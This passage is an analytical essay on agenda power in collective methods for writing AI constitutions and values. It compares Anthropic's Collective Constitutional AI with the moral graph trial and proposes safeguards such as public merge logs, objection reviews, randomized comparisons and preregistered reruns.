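Anthropic faced many of the same choices in Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals using Polis, an online platform for large-scale deliberation. The organizers wrote seed statements to serve as examples and give early participants something to vote on. Moderators removed submissions that were duplicate, hateful, nonsensical or irrelevant. After the vote, the team turned the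 most widely supported statements into a constitution, removing more duplicates and combining similar ideas in the process.

In Constitutional AI, duplicates give an idea more weight. The method trains a model by repeatedly drawing a principle at random and asking which of two answers follows it better. If a list of 50 principles gains a copy of one of them, that idea's share of the draws rises from 2% to almost 4%. Combining similar statements prevents this, but it lets staff influence how much each idea counts and how it is worded.

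Both projects involved agenda power. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, people merged the statements, and participants voted on them in their submitters' words. In the moral graph trial, GPT-4 merged the values and wrote their text under published criteria. Published criteria are easier to check, but participants in Collective Constitutional AI could at least recognize their own sentences.

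Klingefjord and colleagues ran two comparison studies on Polis, each with 300 people. One reused 25 of Anthropic's seed statements. The other covered the abortion scenario and used the first 25 opening messages from the moral graph trial as seeds. Taking seeds from participants is a good way to reduce the organizers' influence. The moral graph process scored higher than the Polis studies on every question relevant to legitimacy. Presentation may explain some of the gap, since Polis users in the abortion study began with strangers' raw messages, while moral graph participants read tidy cards and stories.

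### What participants could judge

Defenders of the moral graph can reasonably reply to much of this that every method gives somebody agenda power. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, that power belongs to a small team at a company, whose influence outsiders can hardly trace. Klingefjord and colleagues emphasize that people can trace each winning value in their graph back to what individual participants said. The prompts and the graph are also public, so a critic who finds a winning value suspicious can look up its edges and read its card.

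That is an advantage, but it is greatest for values in the graph. A critic can't follow an edge to a comparison that nobody made, or use a canonical card to find a distinction that the merge removed.

The other reply is that participants approved of the result. After seeing their own value beside one wiser and one less wise neighbor, 89% said their value's position was fair. However, the paper's appendix describes the 89% as people who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own.

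Under the first description, the 89% may include people whose value had won, who had little reason to complain. If 30% of participants were in that group and all were satisfied, the 11% who objected would make up about 16% of everyone else. The paper also doesn't explain what people saw if their value had no neighbor on one side, which must have been common in a graph with 100 edges among 85 values.

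On either reading, this is decent evidence that people accept losing to the particular value they saw. It isn't evidence about the agenda, because someone who sees two neighbors can't know which other values they could have seen. The paper acknowledges that the survey also didn't ask whether an appropriate group of people had been consulted. A question such as "Is there a value you wanted to compare with yours but couldn't?" would have tested the agenda more directly.

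In response to a different survey question, 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% gained respect for the other participants. These are good outcomes, but the percentages could have been just as high if GPT-4 had chosen a quite different set of stories.

People may also be too forgiving when they notice that someone has manipulated the agenda. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* (Fischbacher and Schudy) reports a laboratory experiment in which committees voted on a series of proposals and could see the agenda. Chairs who controlled the order manipulated it in their own favor, and other members punished them only weakly, partly because chairs returned favors more often than other members did.

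### Safeguards

Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, uses "ontological flattening" to mean turning contested meanings, rooted in particular situations, into a restricted technical category that people treat as neutral and find hard to contest. A canonical card fits this description fairly well. Any method that summarizes 500 interviews has to restrict meanings, so a more useful reform would be to make the result easier to contest.

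Each entry in a public log of merges would contain the participant's original card, the canonical card that replaced it, the model's answer on each merging criterion and the version of the prompt. The log for the 2024 trial would have had roughly 400 entries. At two minutes each, one person could check a random 100 in under four hours. The log should also include the nearby cards that the model decided not to merge, so that readers could find missed merges as well as wrong ones. Some interviews covered people's own abortions, so the log could leave out the transcripts to protect privacy, but then readers couldn't see what the model had dropped when it wrote the original card. Independent auditors could check the transcripts under a confidentiality agreement.

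The software already writes a participant's own card before it looks for a match, so showing that card beside the canonical one would take almost no extra work. But participants may prefer the card based on their own words even if the difference is trivial. If many then refuse the merge, the graph will fill up with duplicates. Asking participants what the canonical card leaves out would be better than asking which card they prefer.

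**A right to object.** When a participant objects to merging two cards, five randomly chosen participants could read both, without knowing who objected, and decide whether they express the same value. Without this review, anyone could keep duplicates in the graph by objecting. If 5% of 400 people objected, these reviews would take 100 short judgments, a small addition to the roughly 1,500 that the trial collected. Participants whose objection fails could still attach a note to the canonical card, such as "only with fellow Christians", so that developers would know about the restriction.

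Assigning all possible comparisons at random would spread the judgments too thinly, but researchers could randomize some of them. Each participant could judge two stories close to their own value and a third drawn at random from all the stories. With 485 participants, the trial would then have about 970 close judgments and 485 random ones. By comparing answers to the same stories, researchers could probably detect a difference in approval of eight percentage points or more between the two groups. They should also randomize the direction of the stories. To check the grouping prompt, they could have people judge 50 of the pairs it had excluded. At 15 judgments per pair, that would take 750 judgments, or 250 participants judging three each.

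Random assignment is less efficient if the software can predict which questions will be useful. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, study methods that choose the comparisons likely to reveal most about a person's preferences. In their simulations, random questions sometimes did as well as these methods, or better, when preferences were unstable or the model of them was wrong. Both problems seem likely with values, so random assignment may lose little efficiency.

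**Independent reruns.** Software can test the effect of different merges on existing data, but testing the scenarios and stories requires new participants. Collecting the new data would be inexpensive. Paying 500 people $12 an hour for 15 minutes each would cost $1,500 before platform fees, and the language model would process about 35,000 tokens per participant, or 17.5 million in total.

The second team should write its own scenarios and prompts, and ideally use a model from another company. The original team would also need to repeat its own process, because people's answers to moral questions can change between sessions, and two runs will differ somewhat even if the organizers have no influence. If the two teams' results disagree much more often than the original team's own runs do, the extra disagreement is a rough measure of how much the organizers' choices matter.

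Reruns also create a risk if the organizers can choose which one to publish. Suppose a developer's favorite value has a 25% chance of winning under any reasonable combination of prompts and cut-offs. If the results are independent, trying eight combinations gives a 90% chance that the value wins in at least one graph. The developer could publish that graph with every vote intact and a complete log of merges. To prevent this, organizers would have to publish their scenarios, prompts and cut-offs before recruiting anyone, and then report every run.
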